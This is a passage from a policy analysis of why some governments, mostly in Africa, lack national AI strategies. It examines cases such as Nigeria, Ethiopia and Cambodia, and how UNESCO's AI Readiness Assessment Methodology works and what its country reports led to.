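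In September, Glory Chidera Madueke's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (allAfrica, 2026) still discussed policies that Nigeria had yet to put together. The November promise was never very realistic, because Tijani made it at a public hearing, which in Nigeria normally comes before the committee's report and the final votes in both chambers.

The delay is not because the government cannot draft a law. The bill already sets out a fairly detailed system, according to WeeTracker. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), an existing body, would sort AI systems by risk and require them to be transparent. High-stakes systems in finance, public administration and surveillance would need a yearly impact assessment. Fines could reach 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of an AI provider's annual revenue. A shortage of money does not explain the delay well either, since extending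 the work of an existing agency should cost less than setting up a new one.

Competition over the mandate to oversee AI fits Nigeria's case better. A separate bill introduced in 2025 would create a National AI Commission, according to *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The national strategy also proposed a governing body for AI. The two bills would therefore give the mandate to different bodies, an existing agency and a new commission, as the theory of competing ministries predicts. *Government data silos threaten Nigeria’s AI ambitions* (Eleanya, June 2026) identified poor cooperation between government bodies as a wider threat to the country's AI plans.

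None of this proves that supporters of the commission held up the digital economy bill. Legislators in many countries introduce bills that never pass. This bill also covers electronic signatures and online services, so a dispute about either could have delayed its rules on AI. To identify the cause, a researcher would need committee records or interviews with the people who negotiated the text.

Nigeria also has a data protection law from 2023, but the government does not seem to have settled on relying on it, since ministers and legislators have put effort into a new law. Godwin Agaba Ochube argues in allAfrica's *Nigeria: Ambition Without Architecture* (2026) that the 2023 law governs what happens to data but not what AI systems do with them. He somewhat overstates the gap, since the law restricts decisions that software makes alone. But he also points out that the Nigeria Deposit Insurance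 Corporation, which protects bank customers' savings, has named algorithmic bias as a risk to financial stability, and the data protection law may not solve that problem.

### Mauritius and the smallest island states

Mauritius has only about 1.3 million people, but in 2018 it became the first African country with an AI strategy. According to the OECD, it has since added a data strategy, AI training for several groups and an office to manage public-sector data. The AI strategy predates ChatGPT by four years, and the government planned to update it in 2026.

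A small population therefore does not by itself prevent a government from adopting a policy. But Mauritius is one of Africa's richest countries and has a large financial sector, so it had money, skilled people and a commercial reason to act early. Its experience is weak evidence of what to expect in Tuvalu, a Pacific state with about 10,000 people.

Writing a strategy takes about as much work in a small country as in a large one. Suppose it takes four officials six months, or two years of one person's work. That is 0.5% of a year's work for a ministry of 400 people but 20% for a ministry of ten, whose staff may also be responsible for telephone networks, the postal service and the government's website. They might reasonably decide that an undersea cable matters more, or prefer to share the work with their neighbours through a regional body such as the Pacific Islands Forum.

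Four of the explanations predict that a country like Tuvalu would have no national strategy: too few officials, too little money, more urgent needs and reliance on a regional body. A natural experiment could distinguish between them, such as a donor paying experts to draft a strategy. If the government adopted the draft soon afterwards, the obstacle was probably a shortage of staff or money. If it left the draft unadopted, it probably had other priorities or saw no need for a national document.

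### Ethiopia's strategy in wartime

Ethiopia is a least developed country that has been at war for much of this decade. The government founded a national AI centre, now the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, in 2020. War broke out in the northern region of Tigray that November. A peace agreement ended it two years later, but in 2023 the army began fighting militias in neighbouring Amhara. The OECD dates Ethiopia's AI strategy to 2024, when that conflict was still going on.

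Ethiopia adopted an AI strategy despite war and poverty, though they may have delayed it. The strategy came after the Tigray war, which is consistent with the conflict explanation, but nobody can say whether it would have come sooner in peacetime.

The type of war probably matters too. Ethiopia's ministries in Addis Ababa kept working through the fighting. In Sudan, the war that began in April 2023 reached the capital in its first hours and drove much of the government out of the city. The OECD's table does not list Sudan as an adopter, nor does it list Somalia or South Sudan, which have also had long civil wars. The lack of a strategy in these three countries fits the conflict explanation, but they are also very poor and have weak administrations, so it fits the explanations based on money and skills just as well.

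Ethiopia also had two advantages that are not among the six explanations: an institute with a direct interest in a national AI policy, and a prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, who had earlier helped to found the country's cyber-security agency. A leader's personal interest could explain why some poor governments adopt a strategy early while richer ones do not. This explanation is hard to test, though, because almost any early adopter will have had an enthusiast somewhere in government.

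### The obstacles officials named in Nairobi

The OECD's Nairobi workshop, held on 10–11 March 2026, is a source of evidence from officials themselves. The OECD organised it with the French development agency and the British foreign ministry, and Kenya's information ministry was co-host. Officials and experts from 12 African countries took part in a round table on shared challenges, along with panels on agriculture, language models and regulation. The OECD sorted the challenges into seven groups:

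- **Infrastructure.** Internet access is expensive or missing, and computing power is scarce. Data centres also need reliable energy and water. This was one of the obstacles that participants named most consistently.
- **Upkeep.** AI systems need monitoring, maintenance and retraining, but money and staff often run out when a pilot project ends.
- **People.** Countries are short of both technical and regulatory skills, and emigration makes the shortage worse.
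- **Data.** Records are often incomplete or incompatible, and governments enforce data protection unevenly.
- **Money and political support.** Budgets are tight, foreign aid is falling, and AI competes with other needs that may bring quicker results.
- **Governance capacity.** Most countries are still working out clear mandates, coordination between ministries and ways to monitor progress.
- **Regulation.** The technology changes quickly and comes mostly from abroad. Regulators often lack the skills to assess its risks, and responsibility for AI is spread across several ministries.

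The list supports four of the six explanations: lack of skills, lack of money, more urgent needs and divided mandates. It does not include war or a deliberate choice to wait. The OECD discusses existing law, but as a sensible basis for governing AI rather than an obstacle.

However, the round table was about the difficulties of using and governing AI, not why some governments have no strategy. Several of the obstacles, such as a lack of money to maintain a system after its pilot, matter mostly to countries that already have plans to carry out. The participants included Kenya, which has a strategy, and Togo and Uganda, which were still developing theirs. An obstacle that all three share could explain this difference only if it were more severe in some countries than in others, and the OECD does not give figures for each country.

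A government that sends officials to an international workshop on AI is already interested in the subject, so the least interested governments are likely to be missing from the results. Officials who attend have good reasons to mention a lack of money, especially with two foreign funders among the organisers, and less reason to say that their finance minister thinks AI is a distraction. A workshop like this can show which problems officials in several countries recognise and are willing to discuss in front of others, but not how common each problem is or which one caused a policy to stall.

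### Which explanations fit which countries

National income does not explain much about which governments have an AI strategy, at least in Africa. South Africa, Botswana and Gabon are upper-middle-income countries that have not adopted one, while Ethiopia, Rwanda and Senegal have one despite being least developed countries. On average, richer countries are still more likely to have a strategy. Money probably matters more after adoption, when a government has to pay for regulators, training and computing power.

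Botswana also counts against the conflict explanation. It has been peaceful since independence in 1966, yet it came last in Shehu and Onunwa's scoring of African AI policies. War can be a reason for having no policy, but many countries without one have had no war that would explain it.

A lack of skilled officials fits South Africa only if it means too few staff able to check a draft. It does not fit Nigeria's unfinished law, because the text exists. It may well fit the smallest Pacific states, though there it is hard to separate from lack of money. Competition between ministries fits Nigeria best and South Africa in part, and it also fits Cambodia, where responsibility for AI is divided among institutions. But Nigeria and South Africa are both large federal or semi-federal states with many public bodies, so the same evidence could reflect how long it takes to consult them all.

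None of the four histories clearly shows a government choosing to wait or to rely on existing law, but such governments may not be rare. A government that drafts a law or policy leaves committee hearings, missed deadlines and news stories that researchers can use to reconstruct events. One that decides its current laws are enough may leave no public record. Case histories are therefore likely to overrepresent failed attempts relative to deliberate inaction.

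### Whether a government needs a strategy document

Deliberate inaction can also be reasonable. In a handbook, the World Bank asks governments for a strategic approach to AI, which does not necessarily mean a strategy document. The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments on policy, warns against AI strategies that do not account for infrastructure. A plan to put diagnostic software in every clinic, for example, does little good if half the clinics have no reliable electricity.

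The histories give this view some support. South Africa's officials spent six years on a policy and still have none, and some of that time could have gone into training the regulators who already oversee banks and personal data. The department wrote in its withdrawn draft that a general policy "cannot, and should not, address every aspect of AI". Strategies also become outdated quickly, as Mauritius's did, and many have no funding. The OECD advises governments to check what their existing laws cover before they draft new ones. A ministry with ten employees may make better use of a year by doing that review than by writing a national vision for 2035.

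The main objection to having no AI policy is that companies and donors will set the terms. Suppose a foreign company offers a health ministry free software that reads chest X-rays. The offer covers 20 hospitals for two years, and the company keeps copies of the scans. From the third year, it charges $300,000 a year. By then the hospitals have reorganised their work around the software, and the company has a valuable collection of medical images. A ministry that had decided in advance what it wanted from AI might have refused to give up the scans, or insisted on agreeing the third-year price before signing.

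If a government has no list of priorities, each donor pays for whatever it considers important. The country may end up with a farming chatbot, a data centre study and three separate training courses, but nobody to maintain any of them, even though no donor intended this. Falling aid makes the problem worse, because a government with fewer offers finds it harder to turn one down.

According to the OECD, governments that buy commercial language models get advanced systems immediately, but the models may be inaccurate in African languages, and buyers risk depending on a foreign supplier and losing control over their data. Building a model at home gives a government more control, but it is expensive and requires rare skills. The OECD recommends a middle course that combines local data with models for specific purposes. A government needs some kind of plan to choose between these options. Without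 one, the first ministry to sign a contract may make the choice.

Governments with an AI strategy may still work closely with foreign companies. Tunisia has a strategy, and its national computing centre has a partnership with the Chinese company Huawei to build cloud infrastructure. In May 2026 Nigeria's government launched GovGuide Nigeria, an assistant that helps people find public services in English and several Nigerian languages. The developer, Publica AI, built it with the communications ministry, the national AI centre and the American company Meta. These partnerships may benefit Tunisia and Nigeria, but judging that would require seeing the contracts, which would show who owns the data, what the services will cost later and how easily the government can change supplier.

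The objection therefore applies more strongly to having no plan than to having no strategy document. In the X-ray example, the ministry needed a purchasing rule on data ownership and future prices. A government could adopt such a rule in a few pages, name one office to negotiate with suppliers and donors, and publish a short list of projects it wants them to fund. It might still be listed in the inventories as having no AI strategy, but it would bargain from a stronger position than a government with an 80-page strategy that does not mention contracts.

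## How UNESCO's readiness assessment works

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire and consultation on how well a country is prepared for AI. One of the questions is why the country has no AI regulation. Governments that decide they can manage without an AI law otherwise rarely have to explain why in public, so the RAM could supply evidence of deliberate inaction that is missing from case histories.

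UNESCO's member states called for a readiness assessment methodology (RAM) in their 2021 Recommendation. UNESCO's staff drafted it with more than 20 outside experts and launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022. In 2023, UNESCO planned to support more than 50 countries, according to IT Edge News' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. By late 2025, the RAM was under way in over 70, according to UNESCO's submission to a UN commission on science and technology (UNESCO, 2025). That figure counts assessments under way rather than published reports, which take about a year to produce.

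### From the request to the report

The tool's handbook, UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), has an annex with a work plan for UNESCO's field offices. The offices can adapt the plan to each country, but it runs roughly like this:

1. **Choosing the country.** A government asks for an assessment, or UNESCO's headquarters and field offices propose one. The money usually comes from a donor.
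2. **Political support.** UNESCO seeks the backing of senior officials, so that ministries will cooperate with the people doing the work.
3. **The national stakeholder team.** Its members come from UNESCO, the country's National Commission for UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, universities, civil society and business.
4. **The consultant.** A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and combines its answers. UNESCO's headquarters provides support, and an international expert on AI ethics can help.
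5. **The launch.** Senior politicians endorse the project at a public event. UNESCO trains the team, which agrees on a timetable.
6. **Collecting answers.** The team fills in figures from public databases, finds the relevant laws and consults people outside government. At a workshop halfway through, it works out what is missing. UNESCO may go back to senior officials for data that the team could not get.
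7. **The draft.** A wider group comments on the draft report at a final workshop. UNESCO also presents its Ethical Impact Assessment, a companion tool for examining particular AI systems.
8. **Publication.** UNESCO posts the report online, with a roadmap that it has drawn up in consultation with the government. The roadmap recommends which institutions to create or strengthen, but it doesn't bind anyone.

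Chile was the first country to finish the assessment, after UNESCO worked with the government and a firm called Foresight Consultancy for a year, according to UNESCO's announcement of the results. UNESCO's 57-page *Chile* (2023) contains the answers to the questionnaire, the results of the consultation and the roadmap. Laos began its assessment in January 2025 and launched its report a year later, according to UNESCO (2026). In Ukraine, UNESCO's partner is a consulting firm, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*.

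The handbook is inconsistent about who runs the assessment. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts it with the team's support. In the annex, the team leads and UNESCO may hire a consultant to coordinate it. If a ministry's representative wants to soften a finding, a consultant who runs the assessment can refuse more easily than one who only compiles what the team submits.

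### The five dimensions

UNESCO divides the questions into five groups, which it calls dimensions. Each contains quantitative questions, answered with a number, and qualitative questions, answered in writing.

| Dimension | Examples of quantitative questions | Examples of qualitative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Score on a cybersecurity index | Does the country have rules for buying AI systems? Can regulators or courts demand information about how a system works? |
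| Social and cultural | Gap between men and women in internet use | Is there enough online material to train AI in every official language? |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending as a share of national income; AI publications per person | Are there AI courses for the general public, and are they free? |
| Economic | Share of job advertisements that require AI skills; companies' spending on AI services | Does the government have a strategy for AI's effects on jobs? |
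| Technical | Share of people with electricity; distance to the nearest data centre | Does the country take part in setting technical standards for AI? |

UNESCO can fill in many of the numbers before the team starts work, because other organisations already publish them. For example, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, publishes figures on internet use. A written answer should name the relevant law or policy and link to it. UNESCO then asks for details and, for nearly every law or policy, whether anyone has assessed how well it works. A country with a data protection law gets eleven follow-up questions, including whether people can delete their data and whether victims of a violation can get compensation.

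Some of the indicators work badly for poor countries. UNESCO measures AI talent concentration by the share of a country's LinkedIn members who have AI skills or jobs. Where only a small professional elite uses LinkedIn, that share may look high even though the country has few specialists. Other indicators divide small counts by population. One AI ethics conference in a country of 600,000 people works out at 1.7 per million, five times the rate for a country of 60 million that held 20.

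The RAM also contains very little on adoption. Its closest measure is companies' spending on AI services, a figure many statistical offices in low-income countries are unlikely to have. UNESCO does not ask how many people or public offices use AI. A country could therefore look unprepared in its report while millions of its people already use foreign chatbots on their phones.

The questions on public purchasing are more practical. UNESCO asks whether the state needs special approval to buy an AI system and whether there is a list of certified suppliers. A ministry with a good purchasing rule but no national strategy could get credit for that rule. But UNESCO does not ask whether contracts specify who owns the data or what the system will cost in later years. Free X-ray software might turn out to be a bad deal on either point.

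### Ten follow-ups on a national AI strategy

If the country has an AI strategy, the team should name it, link to it and answer ten further questions.

| UNESCO asks whether | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Anyone has assessed the strategy's efficacy | What the assessment found |
| It has an ethical component | Whether that is one paragraph or a set of rules |
| A diverse team wrote it, including women and minorities | How much influence each member had |
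| Officials consulted academics, business and civil society | Whether the text changed as a result |
| It refers to AI's effects on human rights | Whether anyone has to prevent the harmful ones |
| It has a detailed implementation plan | Whether the work is on schedule |
| A dedicated body leads the implementation | Whether that body has staff and powers |
| It allocates a budget to its measures | Whether the finance ministry has released the money |
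| It requires impact assessments before AI goes into use in certain fields | Who reads them and can stop a project |
| It provides for monitoring and evaluation | Whether anyone has published the results |

Careful answers would distinguish a funded plan from a promotional document. UNESCO does not combine the answers into a total score or set a pass mark. It encourages teams to go beyond the listed questions where other details would reveal a strength or a problem.

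But many of these questions have no clear yes or no answer, and the handbook gives no criteria for borderline cases. Benin's strategy has an estimated cost, part of which donors and companies are supposed to meet. One consultant might accept that as a budget allocation and another might not. Zambia keeps its AI indicators in a wider policy on information technology, so whether its AI strategy "includes" monitoring depends on how strictly the consultant reads the question. A good written answer would explain the arrangement, but a reader who reduces it to yes or no would be left with only the consultant's guess.

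### What a country without a strategy is asked

If a country has no national AI strategy, UNESCO asks for any law or strategy that affects AI indirectly, such as a data protection law, an anti-discrimination law or a general digital strategy. All but one of the ten follow-up questions, the one about efficacy, apply to a strategy "or equivalent", so the team can answer those nine about the digital strategy instead. A country with a funded digital strategy and an office to run it may have better answers than a country with an unfunded AI strategy.

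UNESCO next asks whether the country has enacted any binding AI regulation or soft law, such as guidelines for public purchasing. If the country has no regulation, the team should say whether it is preparing some and, if it is not, "state the reasons why such regulation has not yet been enacted". Elsewhere, UNESCO asks which ministries are responsible for AI and what the main challenges are in developing AI regulations and policies. It notes in its guidance that the challenges may be a lack of resources, a lack of capacity or "specific political challenges", and that each may need a different response.

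These categories overlap with the explanations for missing policies in the case histories, and the answers could help to tell those explanations apart. But UNESCO asks for reasons only when a country lacks regulation, not when it lacks a strategy. A government with no strategy can give its reasons under the general question about challenges, but one that doesn't want a strategy may not consider that a challenge. The question about regulation also treats binding rules and soft law together, so a country with one set of voluntary guidelines can answer "yes" and never explain why it has no AI law.

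The wording "not yet" also suggests that regulation is only a matter of time. The foreword to UNESCO's handbook calls self-regulation insufficient, and one purpose of each report is to identify the institutional changes a country needs in order to write or strengthen a national AI strategy. A RAM report that recommends a strategy is therefore weak evidence that the country needs one. Better evidence would be a specific gap that existing law cannot fill, such as a regulator with no power to inspect a credit-scoring model.

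UNESCO does not require a country to have an AI strategy before assessing it. Cambodia had no finalised strategy when it was assessed, according to the OECD's entry for the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026).

### No ranking, borrowed numbers and permitted gaps

UNESCO decided not to rank countries. It wants governments to exchange ideas and collect missing data, and a low rank might discourage some from taking part. Without a score, assessment teams also have less reason to pick the answers that earn more points. But ministers can more easily ignore a long report than a headline about a low ranking.

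Borrowing figures from other organisations saves money and spares small statistical offices work they may be unable to do. But any faults in those figures carry over into the RAM. UNESCO points teams to the 2018 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for the difference between boys' and girls' science results. Few African countries took part in that round, and its results were five years old when the handbook came out. Governments can update borrowed figures, and a team can use local data where an international source doesn't cover the country, even if the two are not fully comparable.

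UNESCO also accepts that a team may not be able to answer every question, and asks only for enough information to cover each category within the five dimensions. This is fairer to a country with poor statistics than an index that treats missing data as a zero. But a blank can mean that the country has no such policy, that nobody could find the information or that a ministry refused to provide it. These have very different implications, so the team should explain any blanks it leaves.

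The scope of the work depends on the budget. UNESCO may pay for one consultant per country in some places and one consultant for several countries in others. If, for example, a donor pays for 60 days of a consultant's time, a consultant assigned to one country has time to interview regulators and travel outside the capital. With three countries to cover, the consultant has 20 days for each, which is perhaps enough to find the laws and copy the statistics but not to discover whether anyone enforces the laws.

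### The government's part and candour

The RAM assesses the government, which also takes part in the assessment. Its officials sit on the national team, supply unpublished data and help shape the roadmap. In El Salvador and India, bodies responsible for AI policy helped assess the results of their own work. UNESCO prepared El Salvador's report with the national AI agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. In India it worked with the government's own AI programme, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

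Cooperation helps because officials know which draft laws are waiting for a minister's signature and which offices exist only on paper. They are also more likely to carry out recommendations they helped write. An outside critic could be blunter but might never get access to government files.

UNESCO's safeguards are the independent consultant, the academics and civil society groups on the team, the final workshop and publication. UNESCO also mentions peer review of reports at its 2025 global forum on AI ethics. These safeguards should catch plain errors, such as a claim that a law is in force when parliament hasn't passed it. They are less useful for facts that only the government knows. For example, UNESCO asks whether the state informs people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them. If a police force uses such a system secretly, neither the consultant nor the academic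 on the team is likely to find out from the ministry.

Reports can also be published late. Egypt's communications ministry launched the country's report at a public event before the text was public, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*. Journalists could not check the ministry's summary until the text was published.

Still, the reports can criticise the governments they assess. UNESCO says Chile's assessment found major problems in how ministries coordinate on data. Many of the other weaknesses it cites concern skills, research money and rural internet access, which a government can easily admit to because they strengthen its case for aid. An admission that officials had ignored their own strategy, or had bought a surveillance system without any legal basis, would be much stronger evidence of candour.

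In 2024 Brazil, then chair of the G20 group of large economies, sent governments a questionnaire adapted from the RAM. Seventeen members answered, and fifteen reported having guidelines on the ethical challenges of AI, according to the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024), which UNESCO co-wrote. The exercise involved less outside checking than the RAM, and many of the toolkit's descriptions of national institutions are quotations supplied by the governments concerned. Readers can learn from them which office is in charge, but not whether it does its job.

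### How quickly the answers go out of date

UNESCO describes readiness as a "dynamic status" and each report as a picture of one moment, so a report may soon be out of date. The G20 toolkit, published in September 2024, listed a 2023 executive order as the United States entry in its table of national strategies, policies and plans. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026) notes that the US government revoked the order in January 2025, which made the entry obsolete within four months. Because a RAM takes about a year, some of its answers may be wrong before the report comes out.

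Some answers in a RAM report go out of date faster than others. The share of people with electricity rarely changes much in two years, and a constitution's equality clause may stand for decades, but the status of a draft strategy can change in a week. Whether a country has a formal AI policy is therefore worth checking in a more recent source, even if the rest of the report is still useful.

UNESCO's remedy is to let governments request a new assessment and track their progress against the roadmap. It keeps the documents from the first assessment so that the new one can build on them. But the government has to make the request, and a minister who has made no progress on the roadmap has little reason to ask for an official record of that. The handbook also doesn't specify who would pay.

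The questionnaire is also becoming outdated. UNESCO launched it two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of its questions mentions chatbots or generative AI. Teams can discuss these under other headings, such as education or data protection, but some may give them more attention than others. In its 2025 submission, UNESCO listed "refining the methodology" as a task in a current project but didn't describe any changes. The G20 questionnaire, an adaptation rather than a new edition, has a separate dimension for national strategies and gathers more data on how computing resources and skilled people are distributed.

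### Whether two countries' answers can be compared

Some findings can be compared across country reports. Figures for internet use are as comparable as the database allows if both reports take them from the same database for the same year. Whether a data protection law exists is also fairly easy to compare. Judgments about whether a strategy has a "detailed" implementation plan are not easy to compare, because different consultants, working in different years with different budgets, decide what counts as detailed.

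UNESCO did not intend the RAM to rank countries. Prabhakar and colleagues also class it as a tool for national diagnosis and policy dialogue, and argue that it measures something different from a score based on the text of a country's policies. To make countries comparable in their own framework, they define the levels of each score in advance, tie every score to a specific provision, record the date they stopped collecting evidence, and list any evidence they could not find. UNESCO could adopt the last two practices without ranking countries, and they would make its reports easier to use.

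Fixed scores also have drawbacks, because comparing policy texts reveals little about whether a regulator has electricity, staff or a working database. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024) examined Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola and concluded that existing readiness assessments did not adequately capture the position of African states. It called for more qualitative analysis of their strategies and governance. The RAM's written answers allow for such analysis, which is a good reason not to replace them with ticks and crosses.

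UNESCO does not avoid comparison entirely, though. The handbook's foreword promises "comparative information for countries to learn from each other", and UNESCO is preparing a synthesis of completed assessments. Its 2025 submission already generalizes about what "many RAMs" found. Differences in method matter for such statements even without a ranking. If ten reports mention a lack of computing power and twenty do not, some of the twenty countries may have enough of it, while in others the team may have run out of time to assess it.

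### Donors and the choice of countries

Three donors pay for much of the work. UNESCO gives the number of countries in each of their projects:

| Donor | Countries | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity | 4, then 5, then 6 | Began with Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco |
| Government of Japan | 6, then 12, then 6 | Africa and small island states |
| European Commission | 18 | Countries around the world |

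If no country is counted twice, the total is 57 countries, or up to four fifths of those in which the RAM was under way. Japan's projects account for 24 of the 57.

Donor money makes the RAM affordable for governments that would never pay for it themselves. There is no sign that a donor has altered a report's findings, but donors influence which countries UNESCO assesses and what else it works on. The McGovern money, for instance, also pays for a toolkit on AI and nature and a study of AI and gender. A government outside a donor's chosen regions may have to wait, however urgently it needs help. Under UNESCO's stated procedure, governments can request an assessment and UNESCO's offices can suggest countries, but a request doesn't guarantee funding.

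The countries with a RAM report are therefore not a random sample of countries without an AI policy, because each has a government willing to take part and, usually, a donor willing to pay. The least interested governments are probably missing, as they were from the OECD's workshop in Nairobi. This also makes it harder to show that an assessment leads to a strategy. Ghana launched its RAM partly to inform a national AI strategy already on the way, according to CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*. In such cases, the government's earlier decision to write a strategy may explain both the assessment and the strategy that follows.

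## What UNESCO's country reports found and what governments did next

Cambodia's government, like Ghana's, was already working on an AI strategy when UNESCO assessed the country. The report and a later draft of the strategy are public, so readers can compare the government's plans with UNESCO's advice. Cambodia is a least developed country with little AI research and few specialists, which makes it more typical of countries without a policy than Chile is, the first country to complete the assessment.

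### Cambodia's assessment

Cambodia's assessment began on 12 November 2024, according to UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report Cambodia* (2025). The Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology (CADT), which is under the telecommunications ministry, drafted the first answers and sent questions to 21 public bodies. The telecommunications ministry received 137 questions, the education ministry 59 and the health ministry 6. On 4 February 2025, more than 120 people from government, business, universities and civil society reviewed the draft at a workshop, then had two weeks to send comments.

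The ministry that writes Cambodia's AI policy supplied much of UNESCO's evidence about that policy, and the ministry's own academy compiled the answers. The report is still fairly critical. UNESCO wrote that Cambodia "lags in developing its AI ecosystem and governance" and that political tensions between ministries sometimes delayed the collection of information.

Cambodia had no finished AI strategy and no AI law, but two general digital policies, one for the economy and one for government, included some measures on AI. Under a 2017 decree, the ministry licenses technology businesses, including AI suppliers. Cambodia had no special rules for buying AI systems, and public bodies didn't have to tell people when they used one. Courts and regulators had no specific power to demand information about how a system works.

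In April 2025, while the assessment was still under way, the government divided responsibility for AI between ministries. The telecommunications ministry would lead on governance and infrastructure, the science ministry on research and the education ministry on teaching. UNESCO nevertheless warned in its final report that overlapping functions could lead ministries to compete instead of cooperating. The science ministry (MISTI) has since produced its own report, *Artificial Intelligence*, with contributions from other ministries, universities and companies. This could be a sign of rivalry, or the ministry may simply be carrying out its research role.

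Data protection was the most important legal gap. Cambodia's constitution protects the privacy of homes and correspondence, and its e-commerce law requires anyone holding personal information electronically to take reasonable steps to secure it. A broader data protection law, still in draft, would let people see, correct and delete their data, and require companies to assess the risks before using data in ways that could seriously affect people's rights.

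But the draft data protection law covered only private organisations, so people could not use it to see records held by a ministry, even if the ministry's software had refused them welfare. It also had no compensation scheme for people harmed by a data breach, and the regulator might be placed inside the telecommunications ministry. Laws on cybersecurity and access to information were also in draft.

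UNESCO found almost no statistics on AI in the economy, and none for the labour-market questions or companies' spending on AI services. In public services, the government had only a few AI pilot projects. CADT had better data on universities. In its survey of 20 of them, 85% of 921 students had used generative AI for their studies and 75% of 476 lecturers had used it for teaching. The survey covers a well-educated group and cannot show how many Cambodians use AI, but it does show that most of the students and lecturers surveyed were using it before there was a national strategy.

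The people consulted gave three kinds of reasons why AI rules were hard to develop: too few officials with AI skills; too little equipment, data and research money; and divided responsibility. These match three of the explanations in the case histories. Nobody is recorded as saying that Cambodia could manage with existing law or would do better to wait. This is weak evidence that nobody held those views, because the government had already decided to write a strategy and the question was about obstacles.

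Parts of the report show signs of haste. The forewords by the Cambodian minister, Chea Vandeth, and a UNESCO official have the same text, so the minister thanks his own government for its cooperation. A paragraph in the recommendations on AI literacy is about Saudi Arabia's research programme. Public awareness campaigns are given high priority on one page and low on another. These errors are a reason to give less weight to general advice that could have been written for any country. They don't cast doubt on the legal findings, which name statutes that a reader can look up.

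### What Cambodia did with the recommendations

UNESCO made 16 recommendations and gave seven of them high priority. The first was to finish the AI strategy and start carrying it out in 2025–2026.

In June 2025, Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications circulated its *Draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*. It has six priorities and 41 measures. The short-term aim is for Cambodia to become a skilled user of AI, and the long-term aim is to take part in developing it. The table compares some of the recommendations with the ministry's plans.

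| UNESCO's recommendation | The ministry's plan |
|---|---|
| Set indicators and evaluate the strategy regularly | Yearly action plans with indicators, and an evaluation by the end of 2030 |
| Create a permanent advisory body that includes business, universities and civil society | A working group of ministries, with others taking part through existing mechanisms or new ones if necessary |
| Enact the data protection law and extend it to public bodies | A completed draft law under review by other ministries |
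| Set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new AI products | A study of whether a sandbox is feasible, and a separate test environment for finance |
| Write guidelines on the ethical use of AI in each sector | National guidelines that ministries can adapt to their sectors |

The ministry followed the advice on monitoring most closely. It was more cautious about the sandbox, which UNESCO had suggested starting in 2026–2027. Its response was weakest on the advisory body, because a working group of ministries gives companies and citizens' groups no permanent seat.

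In the foreword he signed, Chea Vandeth endorsed the view that "light-touch regulation" is insufficient, but his ministry's draft strategy from the same year commits Cambodia to a "light-touch approach", starting with stronger rules for suppliers and direct regulation of high-risk uses. These positions are compatible if "light-touch" means something different in each, though the draft is the better guide to what the ministry intended to do.

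The ministry planned to finalise the strategy at a national workshop in the first week of July 2025, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Announcement on the Progress of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The OECD's policy database still listed it as a draft in the entry *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), which an OECD analyst updated on 9 June 2026.

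The draft already existed, so a shortage of people able to write it cannot explain those eleven months. It still had to pass an inter-ministerial committee and then the national council on the digital economy, and either step could have been slow. Fighting also broke out on the border with Thailand in late July 2025 and again that December, which may have made AI a lower priority for the government. Without records from the committee or the council, nobody can say which of these mattered most.

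The data protection law has also moved slowly. The ministry described its draft as complete in June 2025, but on 5 August 2026 it held another workshop to review the text before the formal legislative process (Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, 2026). It did not say whether the draft now covered public bodies.

*Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (Chea, 2026) reports the ministry's January 2026 list of its recent achievements in AI. The list included the release of a report on "AI morality", apparently UNESCO's assessment, along with drafts of the strategy and the two laws on data protection and cybersecurity. UNESCO had recommended adopting the strategy and enacting the data protection law, but the government had done neither when the ministry listed the assessment as an achievement.

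### How much the assessment changed Cambodia's strategy

The draft strategy bases its account of the state of AI in Cambodia largely on UNESCO's results and refers readers to the full report. This is good evidence that officials used the assessment.

There is little reason to think that UNESCO's assessment led Cambodia to write an AI strategy. The prime minister had already told the telecommunications ministry to speed up policies and laws on AI, and UNESCO chose Cambodia partly to support the strategy the government was working on. By the time UNESCO completed its report, the strategy was in its second draft, and experts from the UN Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific had also advised on that draft. The ministry was already preparing ethics guidelines based on the UNESCO Recommendation and a guide by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so the guidelines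 in the strategy may owe little to the report.

The assessment could still have changed what the strategy contains. Comparing the drafts from before and after the February 2025 workshop could test this. The workshop probably contributed to the indicators and yearly action plans if they first appeared after participants had asked for rigorous evaluation, but not if they were already in the first draft.

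### Bangladesh

In Bangladesh, too, drafting came before UNESCO's report. The government published an AI strategy in 2020 and a draft AI policy in 2024. By May 2025 its technology division had posted a draft of the assessment, UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The report was launched in Dhaka on 20 November, according to *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025) by BSS, the state news agency. The final text is available as UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).

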